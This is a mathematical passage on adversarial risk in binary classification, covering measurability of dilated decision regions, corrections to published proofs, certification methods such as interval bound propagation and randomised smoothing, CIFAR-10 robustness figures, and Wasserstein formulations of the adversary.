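The mass of $S$ is then $\nu(B)$. If $\nu$ is a single point mass at 0, every set has a mass under the completion, because its mass depends only on whether it contains 0. The same is true for any finite number of point masses. The adversarial risk on a training set therefore exists for every region and every kind of ball.

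A set is universally measurable if it is measurable for the completion of every finite Borel measure. The sets $B$ and $B'$ may depend on the measure. Every Borel set is universally measurable, and Frank notes that completing a measure leaves the masses of Borel sets unchanged. So if the dilations are Borel, the completed measures give the same adversarial risk as the original measures.

Both Pydi and Jog and Awasthi and colleagues prove that the dilation of every Borel region is universally measurable. The proof treats the dilation as a projection. Consider all pairs $(x, x')$ of an input and a point to which the adversary may move it:

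$$\Delta_\epsilon = \{(x, x') : \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

The set $\Delta_\epsilon$ is closed because the norm is continuous. If $A$ is Borel, the pairs in $\Delta_\epsilon$ whose second point lies in $A$ form a Borel set. An input $x$ belongs to $A^\epsilon$ exactly when it is the first point of such a pair, so $A^\epsilon$ is the projection of the set of these pairs onto the first coordinate.

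A projection of a Borel set is called an analytic set, and a classical theorem states that analytic sets are universally measurable. The theorem holds because, for any finite measure, an analytic set contains closed and bounded sets whose mass is arbitrarily close to the smallest mass of a Borel set containing it. The complement $A^c$ is also Borel, so the same argument covers both terms of the risk. On the half-cylinder, the projection $S_1$ is not Borel, but it is analytic and therefore has a length, so the expected loss exists if the inputs with label −1 are uniformly distributed along the axis.

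The theorem holds in every complete separable metric space. A metric space is separable if it has a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point, and complete if every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Both conditions hold for $\mathbb{R}^d$ with any norm. Awasthi and colleagues point out that all norms on $\mathbb{R}^d$ produce the same open sets, so changing from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$ doesn't change which regions are Borel.

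The longer version that Pydi and Jog released in January 2022 extends the result to other losses. It requires the loss to be upper semianalytic, meaning that for every number $c$, the set of inputs with a loss above $c$ is analytic. Every Borel measurable loss has this property. The supremum of the loss over a ball exceeds $c$ exactly when the ball contains a point with a loss above $c$, so the projection argument still works. The extension adds no new regions for the 0-1 loss, because both $A$ and $A^c$ would have to be analytic, and by Suslin's theorem this happens only if $A$ is Borel.

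### Dilating and eroding repeatedly

The projection theorem starts with a Borel region and gives an analytic set, which may not be Borel. This is enough to define the risk, but not always enough for proofs that modify a region in several steps. Opening a region $A$, for example, means eroding it and then dilating the result. If $A$ is Borel, its erosion is the complement of an analytic set. Dilating an analytic set gives another analytic set, but the erosion may not be analytic, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the opening is measurable.

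Awasthi and colleagues want a family of sets that is closed under dilation and erosion. They choose the universal sigma-algebra, which consists of all universally measurable sets and is also closed under complements and countable unions. They state that in $\mathbb{R}^d$ the dilation of a universally measurable set is universally measurable. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) makes the corresponding claim that if a function $f$ is universally measurable, so is its supremum over closed balls.

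The published proof for sets has a gap. It uses the map

$$w(v, x) = (v,\, x + v),$$

where $v$ is a vector in the closed ball $B$ of radius $\epsilon$ around the origin. This map and its inverse are continuous, so $w$ sends universally measurable sets to universally measurable sets. The proof claims that it sends the pairs in $B \times A$ to all of $B \times A^\epsilon$. But for $A = \{0\}$, the image contains only the pairs $(v, v)$, while $B \times A^\epsilon$ contains every pair of points in the ball. To get $A^\epsilon$ from the image we would have to project it onto the second coordinate, and projection can turn a universally measurable set into one that is not.

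The half-cylinder shows that the gap can't be closed in $\mathbb{R}^3$ if the continuum hypothesis holds. This hypothesis states that every uncountable set of real numbers can be matched one to one with the whole line, and it can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. The axioms do imply that there is an uncountable set $X$ of real numbers that is null under every finite Borel measure without point masses. We choose such an $X$ inside $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$, along with a subset $V$ of the same interval that is too irregular to have a length. Under the hypothesis, we can match each $v$ in $V$ with its own number $x(v)$ in $X$. Let $S$ be the set of points $(v, x(v))$ in the plane.

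For any finite Borel measure on the plane, only countably many horizontal lines have positive mass, and each of these lines contains at most one point of $S$. The rest of $S$ is null because its second coordinates lie in $X$. So $S$ is universally measurable, but its projection onto the first axis is $V$. Bending $S$ onto the half-cylinder gives a universally measurable region whose dilation meets the axis in a copy of $V$. If the inputs with label −1 are uniformly distributed along the axis, the adversarial risk of this region is undefined. The closure claim for Euclidean balls in $\mathbb{R}^3$ therefore cannot be proved from the standard axioms, either for sets or for functions.

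Awasthi and colleagues had already withdrawn a broader version of the claim, made in their original conference paper, that dilation preserves universal measurability in any metric space. The extended version, which also corrects the existence theorem, calls this an error. For metric spaces, it now claims only that Borel regions in a complete separable space have universally measurable dilations, which is all the projection argument supports. It still claims that dilation preserves universal measurability in $\mathbb{R}^d$.

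Repeated dilations and erosions with open balls produce measurable sets, because every dilation is open and every erosion is closed. With closed balls, the sets are also measurable when both class measures have densities, by the argument in the next subsection. If either class has no density, a proof that uses opening or closing with closed balls has to show separately that the resulting sets are measurable.

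### Lebesgue measurable regions

A set in $\mathbb{R}^d$ is Lebesgue measurable if it differs from a Borel set only by a set of zero volume. The closed-ball dilation of any set $A$ is Lebesgue measurable because, by the lemma on porous sets in the previous section, it differs only by a set of zero volume from the open-ball dilation, which is open and therefore Borel. This holds even if $A$ itself is not measurable. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ have densities, we can integrate those densities over the dilations, so the adversarial risk exists for every region.

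The conference paper by Pydi and Jog makes a stronger claim, that the risk is well defined for every Lebesgue measurable region and any data distribution. Its theorem assumes densities only to show that the closed-ball risk equals the distance-based one. The theorem relies on an incorrect remark in the paper's notation section that the Lebesgue measurable sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$ are the same as the universally measurable ones. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* describes the universal sigma-algebra as smaller than the completion under any Borel measure.

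Every universally measurable set is Lebesgue measurable, because a normal distribution on $\mathbb{R}^d$ has the same null sets as volume. The converse fails for $d \geq 2$ because a flat set has zero volume however irregular it is. Let $V$ be a subset of [0, 1] that has no length, and place a copy of it on the horizontal axis of the plane. The copy lies on a line, which has zero area, so it is Lebesgue measurable with area zero. But the uniform distribution on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) can't assign it a mass. (The converse also fails on the line, where the Cantor set plays the role of the segment.)

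The same kind of set contradicts the theorem. Suppose the inputs with label −1 are uniformly distributed on that segment, and let the positive region be a copy of $V$ at height $\epsilon$:

$$A = \{(v, \epsilon) : v \in V\}.$$

This region also has zero area, so it is Lebesgue measurable. With Euclidean balls, the adversary can move $(t, 0)$ to height $\epsilon$ only by going straight up, which uses the whole budget. The loss at $(t, 0)$ is therefore 1 exactly when $t$ is in $V$, and its expectation doesn't exist.

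A distribution is called singular if it puts all its mass on a set of zero volume. Real data can easily be singular. If one pixel is black in every image in a collection, all the images lie in a flat subset of the input space, and the distribution has no density on the whole space. When the distribution is singular and the allowed perturbations form a closed ball, Lebesgue measurable decision regions do not guarantee that the expected adversarial loss exists, but Borel regions do.

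The remark that equates the two families no longer appears in the notation section of the January 2022 version, nor in that of Pydi's thesis. But the January version's introduction still describes the risk as well defined for any Lebesgue measurable region in Euclidean space, which requires an additional assumption about the data, such as densities for both classes. In the thesis, Pydi still prefers the Lebesgue sets to the Borel sets because dilations of regions are always Lebesgue measurable. This is true, but it doesn't guarantee that a singular distribution assigns those dilations a probability.

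### Perturbation sets other than balls

If the adversary's permitted moves can vary arbitrarily from one input to the next, even a threshold classifier on the line can have a loss without an expectation. Ashtiani and colleagues give an example with inputs uniform on [0, 2]. Their classifier gives the label +1 below 1 and −1 from 1 upward. Let $M$ be a subset of (0, 1) that has no length, and let the adversary's options at $x$ be

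- the part of $(x - r, x + r)$ inside (0, 1), if $x$ is below 1 and not in $M$;
- the part of $(x - r, x + r)$ inside (1, 2), if $x$ is above 1;
- the whole interval (0, 2), if $x$ is in $M$ or equals 1.

For every $x$ strictly between 0 and 2, the permitted set is an open interval that contains $x$. But the adversary can cross the threshold only from 1 and from the points of $M$. If the true labels agree with the classifier, the loss is 1 exactly on $M$ and at the point 1. This set has no length, so the adversarial risk does not exist. (Ashtiani and colleagues require only that $M$ is not Borel. Choosing a set without a length also rules out a rescue by completing the measure.)

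They fix this by requiring that each permitted set $U(x)$ be open and that the moves be symmetric, meaning that $z$ is in $U(x)$ exactly when $x$ is in $U(z)$. As with balls, symmetry makes the set of inputs that can reach $A$ equal to the union of the sets $U(a)$ over all $a$ in $A$, which is open because each $U(a)$ is. The example violates symmetry because the adversary can move any point of $M$ to 1.5 but can't move 1.5 back below 1.

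Neither openness nor symmetry is enough alone. The sets in the example are open, and closed balls are symmetric, but both can produce a dilation that is not Borel. The two properties together are sufficient but not necessary, since dilating a Borel region by closed balls gives a measurable set once we complete the measures.

If the set of all permitted pairs $(x, x')$ is Borel, the projection argument shows that the inputs the adversary can move into a Borel region form an analytic set. This condition requires neither openness nor symmetry. Image rotations of up to ten degrees satisfy it when the rotated image depends continuously on the original and the angle, because the pairs of an image and its rotated copy then form a closed set. The example fails this condition because the inputs that the adversary can move to 1.5 include all of $M$ and no other point below 1.

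We can also restrict the adversary to measurable attack maps. We do this in the next part of the theory, where we treat attacks as changes of the data distribution.

### How much this matters

Pydi and Jog concede that ignoring measurability may be harmless in applied research. It is harmless for a trained neural network with a continuous score, because the positive region is open or closed, depending on the label of a zero score, and the adversarial risk therefore exists with any of the usual balls. The risk also exists for a decision tree that compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold, since the tree divides the space into finitely many boxes. A trained classifier is unlikely to have the half-cylinder set as its positive region. The training error under attack always exists because it is an average over finitely many examples.

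The trouble starts with theorems about the smallest risk that any region can have. A proof that a best region exists often begins with a sequence of regions whose risks approach the minimum and then constructs a limit. Awasthi and colleagues use the set of points that belong to infinitely many members of the sequence,

$$\bigcap_{N \ge 1} \; \bigcup_{n \ge N} A_n.$$

Even if every $A_n$ is open, this limit may be neither open nor closed. If the $A_n$ are Borel, so is the limit, and its risk therefore exists when the measures are completed. Dilating or eroding the limit can again produce a set that is not Borel.

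Pydi and Jog report that neglecting these issues has led to incorrect proofs and insufficient assumptions in theoretical work. Their own theorem on Lebesgue measurable regions and the closure claim of Awasthi and colleagues also contain errors, even though both papers set out to treat measurability with care. Both errors affect only unusual regions or distributions without densities, and the risk of every Borel region is still well defined.

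A theorem about adversarial risk should therefore state:

- whether the balls are open or closed, or, for other perturbation sets, which condition makes the set of inputs that can reach a region measurable;
- the input space, and the family of regions over which the theorem holds or the minimum is taken;
- whether $P_0$ and $P_1$ are Borel measures or their completions;
- whether both classes have densities, only one does, or neither does;
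- why each new set is measurable, if the proof takes limits of regions or dilates and erodes them repeatedly.

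## Computing the loss for a given classifier

If a classifier's score is continuous, its adversarial risk is guaranteed to exist. The adversarial loss at each input depends on the lowest or highest score in the perturbation ball. If the score is linear, a short formula gives both extremes. For a neural network, finding them can take exponential time, so analysts usually compute lower and upper bounds on the loss instead.

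### Linear scores

Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with $w \neq 0$. A move $v$ changes the score by $w \cdot v$. The most that a move of length 1 can add to the score is the dual norm of $w$,

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} w \cdot v.$$

A move can lower the score by as much as it can raise it, because $-v$ is as long as $v$. The scores in the closed ball around $x$ therefore range from $f(x) - \epsilon\|w\|_*$ to $f(x) + \epsilon\|w\|_*$. If a zero score means −1, the loss is 1

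- for label +1, when $f(x) \le \epsilon\|w\|_*$;
- for label −1, when $f(x) > -\epsilon\|w\|_*$.

For a correctly classified input, this amounts to comparing $\epsilon$ with $|f(x)|/\|w\|_*$, the distance from $x$ to the boundary.

The dual norm depends on the adversary's best perturbation. The best $\ell_2$ perturbation is parallel to $w$, so the dual of $\ell_2$ is $\ell_2$ itself. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary does best to move every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$, and the effects add up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$. An $\ell_1$ adversary, whose absolute changes may total at most $\epsilon$, does best to change only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the dual of $\ell_1$ is $\ell_\infty$.

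For example, let $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, and take the input $x = (3, 1)$ with label +1. Its score is $9 + 4 - 5 = 8$. With $\epsilon = 1.5$, only the $\ell_\infty$ adversary succeeds.

| Norm of the ball | $\lVert w\rVert_*$ | Distance to the boundary | Best attack at $\epsilon = 1.5$ | Score there | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 5 | 1.6 | (2.1, −0.2) | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (1.5, −0.5) | −2.5 | 1 |
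| $\ell_1$ | 4 | 2 | (3, −0.5) | 2 | 0 |

*Corrigendum to: Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) states that in the $\ell_2$ case, when $w$ has length 1, the loss is 1 exactly when $y f(x) \le \epsilon$, and describes this as the ordinary 0-1 loss shifted horizontally. Computing the adversarial risk of a linear classifier therefore takes no more work than computing its ordinary risk.

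The formula extends to several classes with scores $w_i \cdot x + b_i$. An input of class $y$ has loss 0 if its score for $y$ exceeds its score for every other class $j$ by more than $\epsilon\|w_y - w_j\|_*$.

If inputs have a limited range, as pixel values do, the formula can overstate the strength of the attack. Suppose coordinates in the example can't be negative, and let $\epsilon = 1.25$ in $\ell_\infty$. The best unrestricted attack moves the input to (1.75, −0.25), where the score is −0.75. With the restriction, the best attack moves it to (1.75, 0), where the score is 0.25, so the loss is 0.

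### Why neural networks are harder

Most neural networks alternate linear maps with nonlinear units, commonly the ReLU, which replaces a number $z$ with $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU network is linear on each part of the input space where the same units are active. Minimising the score over one part is easy, but $n$ units can be active or inactive in up to $2^n$ combinations.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits Katz and colleagues with proving that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A small construction based on the satisfiability problem shows why verification is hard. Given a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", each with three different variables, the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. No known algorithm solves this problem in polynomial time.

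Give each variable a coordinate $x_i$ in [0, 1], where 1 means true. A variable in a clause has the value $x_i$, or $1 - x_i$ if it is negated. With $l_1, l_2, l_3$ for the three values in a clause, define

$$f(x) = \sum_{\text{clauses}} \max(0,\, 1 - l_1 - l_2 - l_3) \;+\; \sum_i \min(x_i, 1 - x_i) \;-\; \tfrac12.$$

A small ReLU network can compute this score, since $\min(x_i, 1-x_i) = x_i - \max(0, 2x_i - 1)$ on $[0,1]$. The cube $[0,1]^n$ is the closed $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $1/2$ around the point whose coordinates are all $1/2$. At that point, the score is $(n-1)/2$ and the label is $+1$.

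If some choice of values satisfies all clauses, both sums are 0 at that point and the score is −1/2. If none does, the score is at least 1/2 throughout the cube. Let $p$ be the second sum at a point $x$ of the cube. If every coordinate of $x$ is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1, at least one clause is false at the rounded point. That clause's three values are 0 at the rounded point, so they add up to at most $p$ at $x$. The first sum is therefore at least $1 - p$, which gives $f(x) \ge 1 - p + p - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. So the adversary can change the label exactly when the clauses are satisfiable, and a fast exact method for the loss would also solve satisfiability.

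This is a worst-case result, and many individual inputs of trained networks are easy to decide.

### Bounding the loss from both sides

One point $x'$ in the ball with the wrong label proves that the loss is 1. A certificate, meaning a proof that the whole ball has the correct label, shows that it is 0. Some inputs may have neither. On any test set, therefore,

$$\text{share with a found error} \;\le\; \text{adversarial error} \;\le\; 1 - \text{share certified as correct}.$$

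The first share includes the inputs misclassified without an attack. Certified accuracy is at most the true accuracy under attack, which is at most the accuracy measured under any particular attack. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the last of these as an upper bound on the accuracy a complete verifier could certify.

Many certificates show only that the label is stable, as Brau and colleagues stress, so the evaluator also has to check that the label is correct at $x$.

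The two proofs need different access to the classifier. Ashtiani and colleagues observe that a single query reveals an ordinary error, but finding out whether an input is vulnerable may take many more. They prove that for some simple families of classifiers, no fixed number of queries is enough to certify robustness. The network certificates described next therefore use the weights, except for randomised smoothing, which changes the classifier.

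### Computing a certificate

Take the small ReLU network

$$f(x) = \max(0, x+1) - \max(0, x) - 0.25$$

on the real line, and the input 0 with label +1 and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The score at 0 is 0.75. It first reaches zero at −0.75, so the loss is 0.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range for each unit in turn. For inputs in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the first unit lies in $[0.5, 1.5]$ and the second in $[0, 0.5]$. The lowest value consistent with these ranges is $0.5 - 0.5 - 0.25 = -0.25$, so IBP can't certify the input. This value combines the lowest value of the first unit, reached at $-0.5$, with the highest value of the second, reached at $0.5$, but no single input produces both. For this network, IBP succeeds only for $\epsilon < 0.375$, half the true distance. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) says IBP needs the least computation of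 the incomplete verifiers, which are verifiers that may fail to certify a robust input.

A complete verifier decides every input, given enough time. The usual method is branch and bound, which splits the problem when the bounds are too loose, according to whether some unit is on or off, and bounds each case separately. In the example, only the second unit can switch within the ball. When it is off, $x \le 0$ and the score is $x + 0.75$, which is at least 0.25. When it is on, the score is 0.75. The score is positive in both cases, so the verifier certifies the input. The verifier $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN combines such splits with linear bounds on the units, which are tighter than intervals. Its running time can still double with each additional unit it splits.

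Another certificate extends the linear formula. If the score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, it can't reach zero within any distance below $|f(x)|/K$. Such a $K$ is called a Lipschitz constant, and the smallest one for a linear score is $\|w\|_*$. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this certificate for Euclidean balls. In the example, $K = 1$ gives the exact distance of 0.75. A common estimate of $K$, which is quick to compute, is the product of the constants of the separate layers. Here it gives $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2 = 2$, which certifies a distance of only 0.375. According to Brau and colleagues, this product is typically far too large for ordinary networks, and the usual remedy is to build every layer with a constant of 1. Certifying an input then takes only one evaluation of the network.

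Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and outputs the label that the original classifier gives most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate and the winning label has probability $p > 1/2$. The smoothed label then can't change at any Euclidean distance below

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal. If the original region is a half-space whose boundary is at distance $d$ from $x$, then $p = \Phi(d/\sigma)$ and the formula returns $d$. A half-space is the worst case among all regions with the same $p$.

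Because $p$ is estimated from samples, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.993. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that bound gives a certified radius of about 1.23. Among 10,000 certificates at that confidence, an average of up to ten could be wrong.

The certificate also doesn't bound the adversarial risk of the original region. In the example with inputs uniform on [0, 4], adding every rational in [0, 2) to $[2, \infty)$ greatly raises the adversarial risk. But the noisy input is rational with probability zero, so smoothing turns both regions into $(2, \infty)$, which has the same adversarial risk as $[2, \infty)$.

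For the smoothed classifier itself, the certified radius may be smaller than the true one. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) finds a gap on CIFAR-10 between certified accuracy and accuracy under a gradient attack. It attributes part of the gap to the standard certificate, which ignores the Lipschitz constant of the original network.

### How wide the gap is on CIFAR-10

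Researchers often compare methods on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 8/255. The usual attack is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both bounds for AD-CERT, a network trained to be certifiable. Its results are for the CIFAR-10 validation set, while the RobustBench result Bunzel uses is from the standard test set.

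| Network | Clean accuracy | After AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Its adversarially trained teacher (Melis and colleagues) | 73.55% | 41.99% | None of 10 inputs |
| SortNet (listed by Melis and colleagues) | 54.84% | Not listed | 40.39% |
| Most robust model in RobustBench (Bunzel) | 93.6% | 75.28% | Not listed |

For AD-CERT, the adversarial error on this set is between 63.31% and 64.16%, a gap of 0.85 percentage points. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists similarly narrow gaps for older methods at the same radius. For example, a network trained with IBP has 35.4% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy.

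The teacher has the same architecture as AD-CERT but was trained only against attacks. Melis and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten inputs, and it certified none of them. They report the certified accuracy as approximately zero, but if the ten were a random sample, a true certified share of up to 26% would still be compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

The best attacked accuracy in the table exceeds the best certified accuracy by about 35 points. These figures come from different networks, so they don't bound the error of either one. The RobustBench model may be almost as robust as it appears, or a better attack may break it.

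Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, often computed with IBP, whereas adversarial training minimizes the lower bound that an attack provides. De Palma notes that using the upper bound makes networks easier to verify but reduces their ordinary accuracy. In the table, AD-CERT's accuracy on clean images is about 20 points lower than its teacher's.

Higher certified accuracies in the literature are often for Euclidean balls. Hu and colleagues certify 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, using generated training images. This radius allows a change of 36/255 in a single colour value, or of about 0.65/255 in all 3,072 values at once. The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 contains changes of Euclidean length up to 443/255. BRONet-L, a network from the 2025 paper on block reflector layers, has 70.6% certified accuracy at the same $\ell_2$ radius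 of 36/255 but only 21.0% accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255.

### Where evaluations go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat a failed attack as evidence of robustness. The small network above has a constant score of 0.75 to the right of 0, so its gradient at the input 0.1 is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient from there never moves. But for $\epsilon = 0.9$, the ball around 0.1 contains −0.8, where the score is −0.05 and the predicted label is wrong.

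Evaluations of real networks therefore use several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy under FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, under gradient attacks with 20 and 100 steps, and under AutoAttack, which it says is widely considered the most reliable benchmark. A strong attack can reduce a network's accuracy to zero. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained with the single-step method N-FGSM have 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at one of four perturbation sizes on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset. Networks trained with a ten-step attack keep 4.13% at that size.

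A large drop in accuracy when the attack gets more steps or random starting points suggests that the first estimate was too high. Raising the radius gives another check. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, an attack can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives this grey image a single label, so on a test set with ten equally frequent classes, the true accuracy under attack is at most 10%, and an attack that leaves accuracy above 10% has missed adversarial examples.

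Rounding can change the label of a point on the boundary. For example, the score $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 0.3$ at (0.1, 0.2) is 0 in exact arithmetic, so the label is −1. Standard 64-bit arithmetic gives a score of about $5.6 \times 10^{-17}$ and the label +1, while 32-bit arithmetic gives 0 again. A similar error in calculating a certificate can make it cover a ball that contains a wrongly labeled point. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) cites work by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein on attacks that exploit floating-point errors in certificates. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents such errors if the calculation also accounts for the deployed network's own rounding. Attacks also need checking, because saving an altered image can push it slightly outside the ball.

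Evaluators can also confuse strict and non-strict inequalities. Bao and colleagues give a score of zero the label +1 in the ordinary loss, but their adversarial loss counts it as an error for both labels. An input with label +1 and score zero is therefore correct under the ordinary loss and wrong under the adversarial loss, even if the adversary doesn't move it. Brau and colleagues state that their certificate holds up to and including the certified radius, but at exactly that radius two classes can have equal scores, and the label then depends on how the classifier breaks ties. Their formula for certified accuracy avoids this problem by requiring the margin to be strictly larger. If replacing $>$ with $\ge$, or changing $\epsilon$ by a millionth, visibly changes the result, some inputs are exactly on the edge and the evaluator has to state the convention.

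Finally, bounds on a test set are not yet bounds on the adversarial risk. Let $a$ be the share of $n$ random test inputs with a found error and $c$ the share certified as correct. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$a - t \;\le\; R^\epsilon(A) \;\le\; 1 - c + t, \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This requires test inputs that were not used to choose the classifier, and certificates that are always valid. With $\delta = 0.025$, $t$ is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 inputs, 4.3 for 1,000 and 13.6 for 100. If the AD-CERT figures come from 10,000 such images, the adversarial risk is between about 61.9% and 65.6% at 95% confidence. Most of this interval's width comes from sampling error, so a better attack or verifier would narrow it only slightly.

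*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses only 2,500 test images, a quarter of the total, and omits one of AutoAttack's four methods. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. With that many images, $t$ is 2.7 points, so the choice of images alone could explain the difference.

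## Treating the adversary as a change of distribution, and bounding the smallest risk

To find the smallest adversarial risk any region can have, it helps to describe an attack by its effect on the data as a whole. An adversary that moves every input a little turns the class measures $P_0$ and $P_1$ into new ones, and classifying the altered data is then an ordinary classification problem.

### Attack maps and shifted distributions

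An attack map is a measurable function $f$ with $\|f(x) - x\| \le \epsilon$ for every $x$. The adversary picks one map $f_0$ for inputs with label −1 and another, $f_1$, for inputs with label +1. Its best result against a region $A$ is

$$\sup_{f_0, f_1} \Big[P_0(\{x : f_0(x) \in A\}) + P_1(\{x : f_1(x) \in A^c\})\Big].$$

The second formulation drops the map and looks only at the distributions before and after the attack. A coupling of two measures $Q$ and $Q'$ with the same total mass is a measure $\gamma$ on pairs $(x, x')$ whose first points have the distribution $Q$ and whose second points have the distribution $Q'$. It amounts to a plan for turning $Q$ into $Q'$ by moving mass from $x$ to $x'$. The infinity-Wasserstein distance is the length of the longest move in the best plan, ignoring moves of total mass zero:

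$$W_\infty(Q, Q') = \inf_{\gamma}\; \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x') \sim \gamma} \|x - x'\|.$$

Some coupling always attains this infimum, as *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* notes. So $W_\infty(Q, Q') \le \epsilon$ exactly when some plan moves no mass further than $\epsilon$. The adversary may now replace $P_0$ and $P_1$ by any $P_0'$ and $P_1'$ within this distance, and the risk is

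$$\sup_{W_\infty(P_0,P_0') \le \epsilon,\; W_\infty(P_1,P_1') \le \epsilon} \big[P_0'(A) + P_1'(A^c)\big].$$

The more common Wasserstein distances $W_p$ average the $p$-th power of the distance moved instead of taking its maximum. If all mass starts at 0 and 1% of it moves to 10, then $W_1 = 0.1$ but $W_\infty = 10$. An adversary with a $W_p$ budget of $\epsilon$ can therefore move some inputs much further than $\epsilon$ by leaving others alone, and it can do at least as much damage. (Pydi draws this conclusion too, although his thesis prints the inequality between the distances the wrong way round.)

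Every attack map $f$ gives a coupling, the distribution of $(x, f(x))$, so the second risk is at least as large as the first. Couplings are more flexible because they can split a point mass, while a map must send all of it to one place. In the extended version of their paper, Pydi and Jog place between the two a third adversary that draws $x'$ at random from a distribution that depends on $x$.

### Selecting an attacking point

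Pydi and Jog prove that for a Borel region $A$ and closed balls, both suprema equal the ball-based risk $R^\epsilon(A)$, and that the adversary can attain them. To see that neither supremum exceeds $R^\epsilon(A)$, suppose a coupling moves no mass further than $\epsilon$. Then every point that ends up in $A$ started in the dilation $A^\epsilon$, so $P_0'(A) \le P_0(A^\epsilon)$. The same argument gives $P_1'(A^c) \le P_1((A^c)^\epsilon)$.

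For the other direction, we need a map $\varphi$ that sends every point of $A^\epsilon$ to a point of $A$ at distance at most $\epsilon$ and leaves all other points in place. By the definition of the dilation, each $x$ in $A^\epsilon$ has such a target, but some choices of targets make $\varphi$ non-measurable. Suppose the inputs with label −1 are uniform on [0, 1], let $\epsilon = 1$ and $A = \{0, 1\}$, and let $V$ be a non-measurable subset of [0, 1]. Sending the points of $V$ to 0 and the rest of [0, 1] to 1 moves every input into $A$ by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. But the mass at 0 would have to equal the length of $V$, which is undefined, so the attacked inputs have no distribution.

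Here the adversary can send everything to 0. If $A$ is closed, the adversary can choose the nearest point of $A$, with a fixed rule for ties. But $A = (0, 1)$ has no point nearest to −0.1, so the general proof uses a measurable selection theorem. The theorem applies because the permitted pairs $(x, x')$ with $x'$ in $A$ form a Borel set, and it provides a universally measurable function that picks one such $x'$ for every $x$ in $A^\epsilon$. When $A^\epsilon$ isn't Borel, $\varphi$ can't be Borel either, because $A^\epsilon$ is the set that $\varphi$ sends into $A$. Changing $\varphi$ on a null set of $P_0$ then gives a Borel map with the same risk.

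| Formulations with equal risk | Region | Class measures |
|---|---|---|
| Closed balls, attack maps, $W_\infty$ | Borel | Any, after completion |
| The same three, open balls, distance at most $\epsilon$ | Borel, in $\mathbb{R}^d$ | Both have densities |

The first row holds in every complete separable metric space. Pydi and Jog also claim that the ball-based and $W_\infty$ risks agree for every Lebesgue measurable region in $\mathbb{R}^d$, but this claim relies on their paper's error about such regions. Even assuming that the distributions have densities doesn't fully fix it, because the adversary may shift $P_0$ to a singular distribution that gives $A$ no mass.

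For losses other than the 0-1 loss, a ball may contain no worst point, only points whose losses come arbitrarily close to the supremum. Pydi's thesis proves that the ball-based and $W_\infty$ risks still agree for every upper semianalytic loss. His result for attack maps assumes an upper semicontinuous loss.

### Pairs that cannot both be right

If an input $x_0$ with label −1 and an input $x_1$ with label +1 are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, every region misclassifies at least one of them under attack, because their midpoint lies in both closed $\epsilon$-balls. On a training set of $n$ examples, finding the smallest possible error under attack therefore reduces to a matching problem. Join two examples by an edge if they have different labels and are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. Any region's errors include at least one end of every edge. Conversely, if a set of examples includes an end of every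 edge, the balls around the remaining examples of opposite labels are disjoint, so some region classifies all the remaining examples correctly under attack. By König's theorem for bipartite graphs, the smallest number of examples that touch every edge equals the largest number of edges with no ends in common. If this number is $M$, the smallest training error under attack is $M/n$.

For general distributions, let $\pi$ be a measure on pairs $(x_0, x_1)$ at distance at most $2\epsilon$ that uses no more mass than $P_0$ and $P_1$ have anywhere. For each pair,

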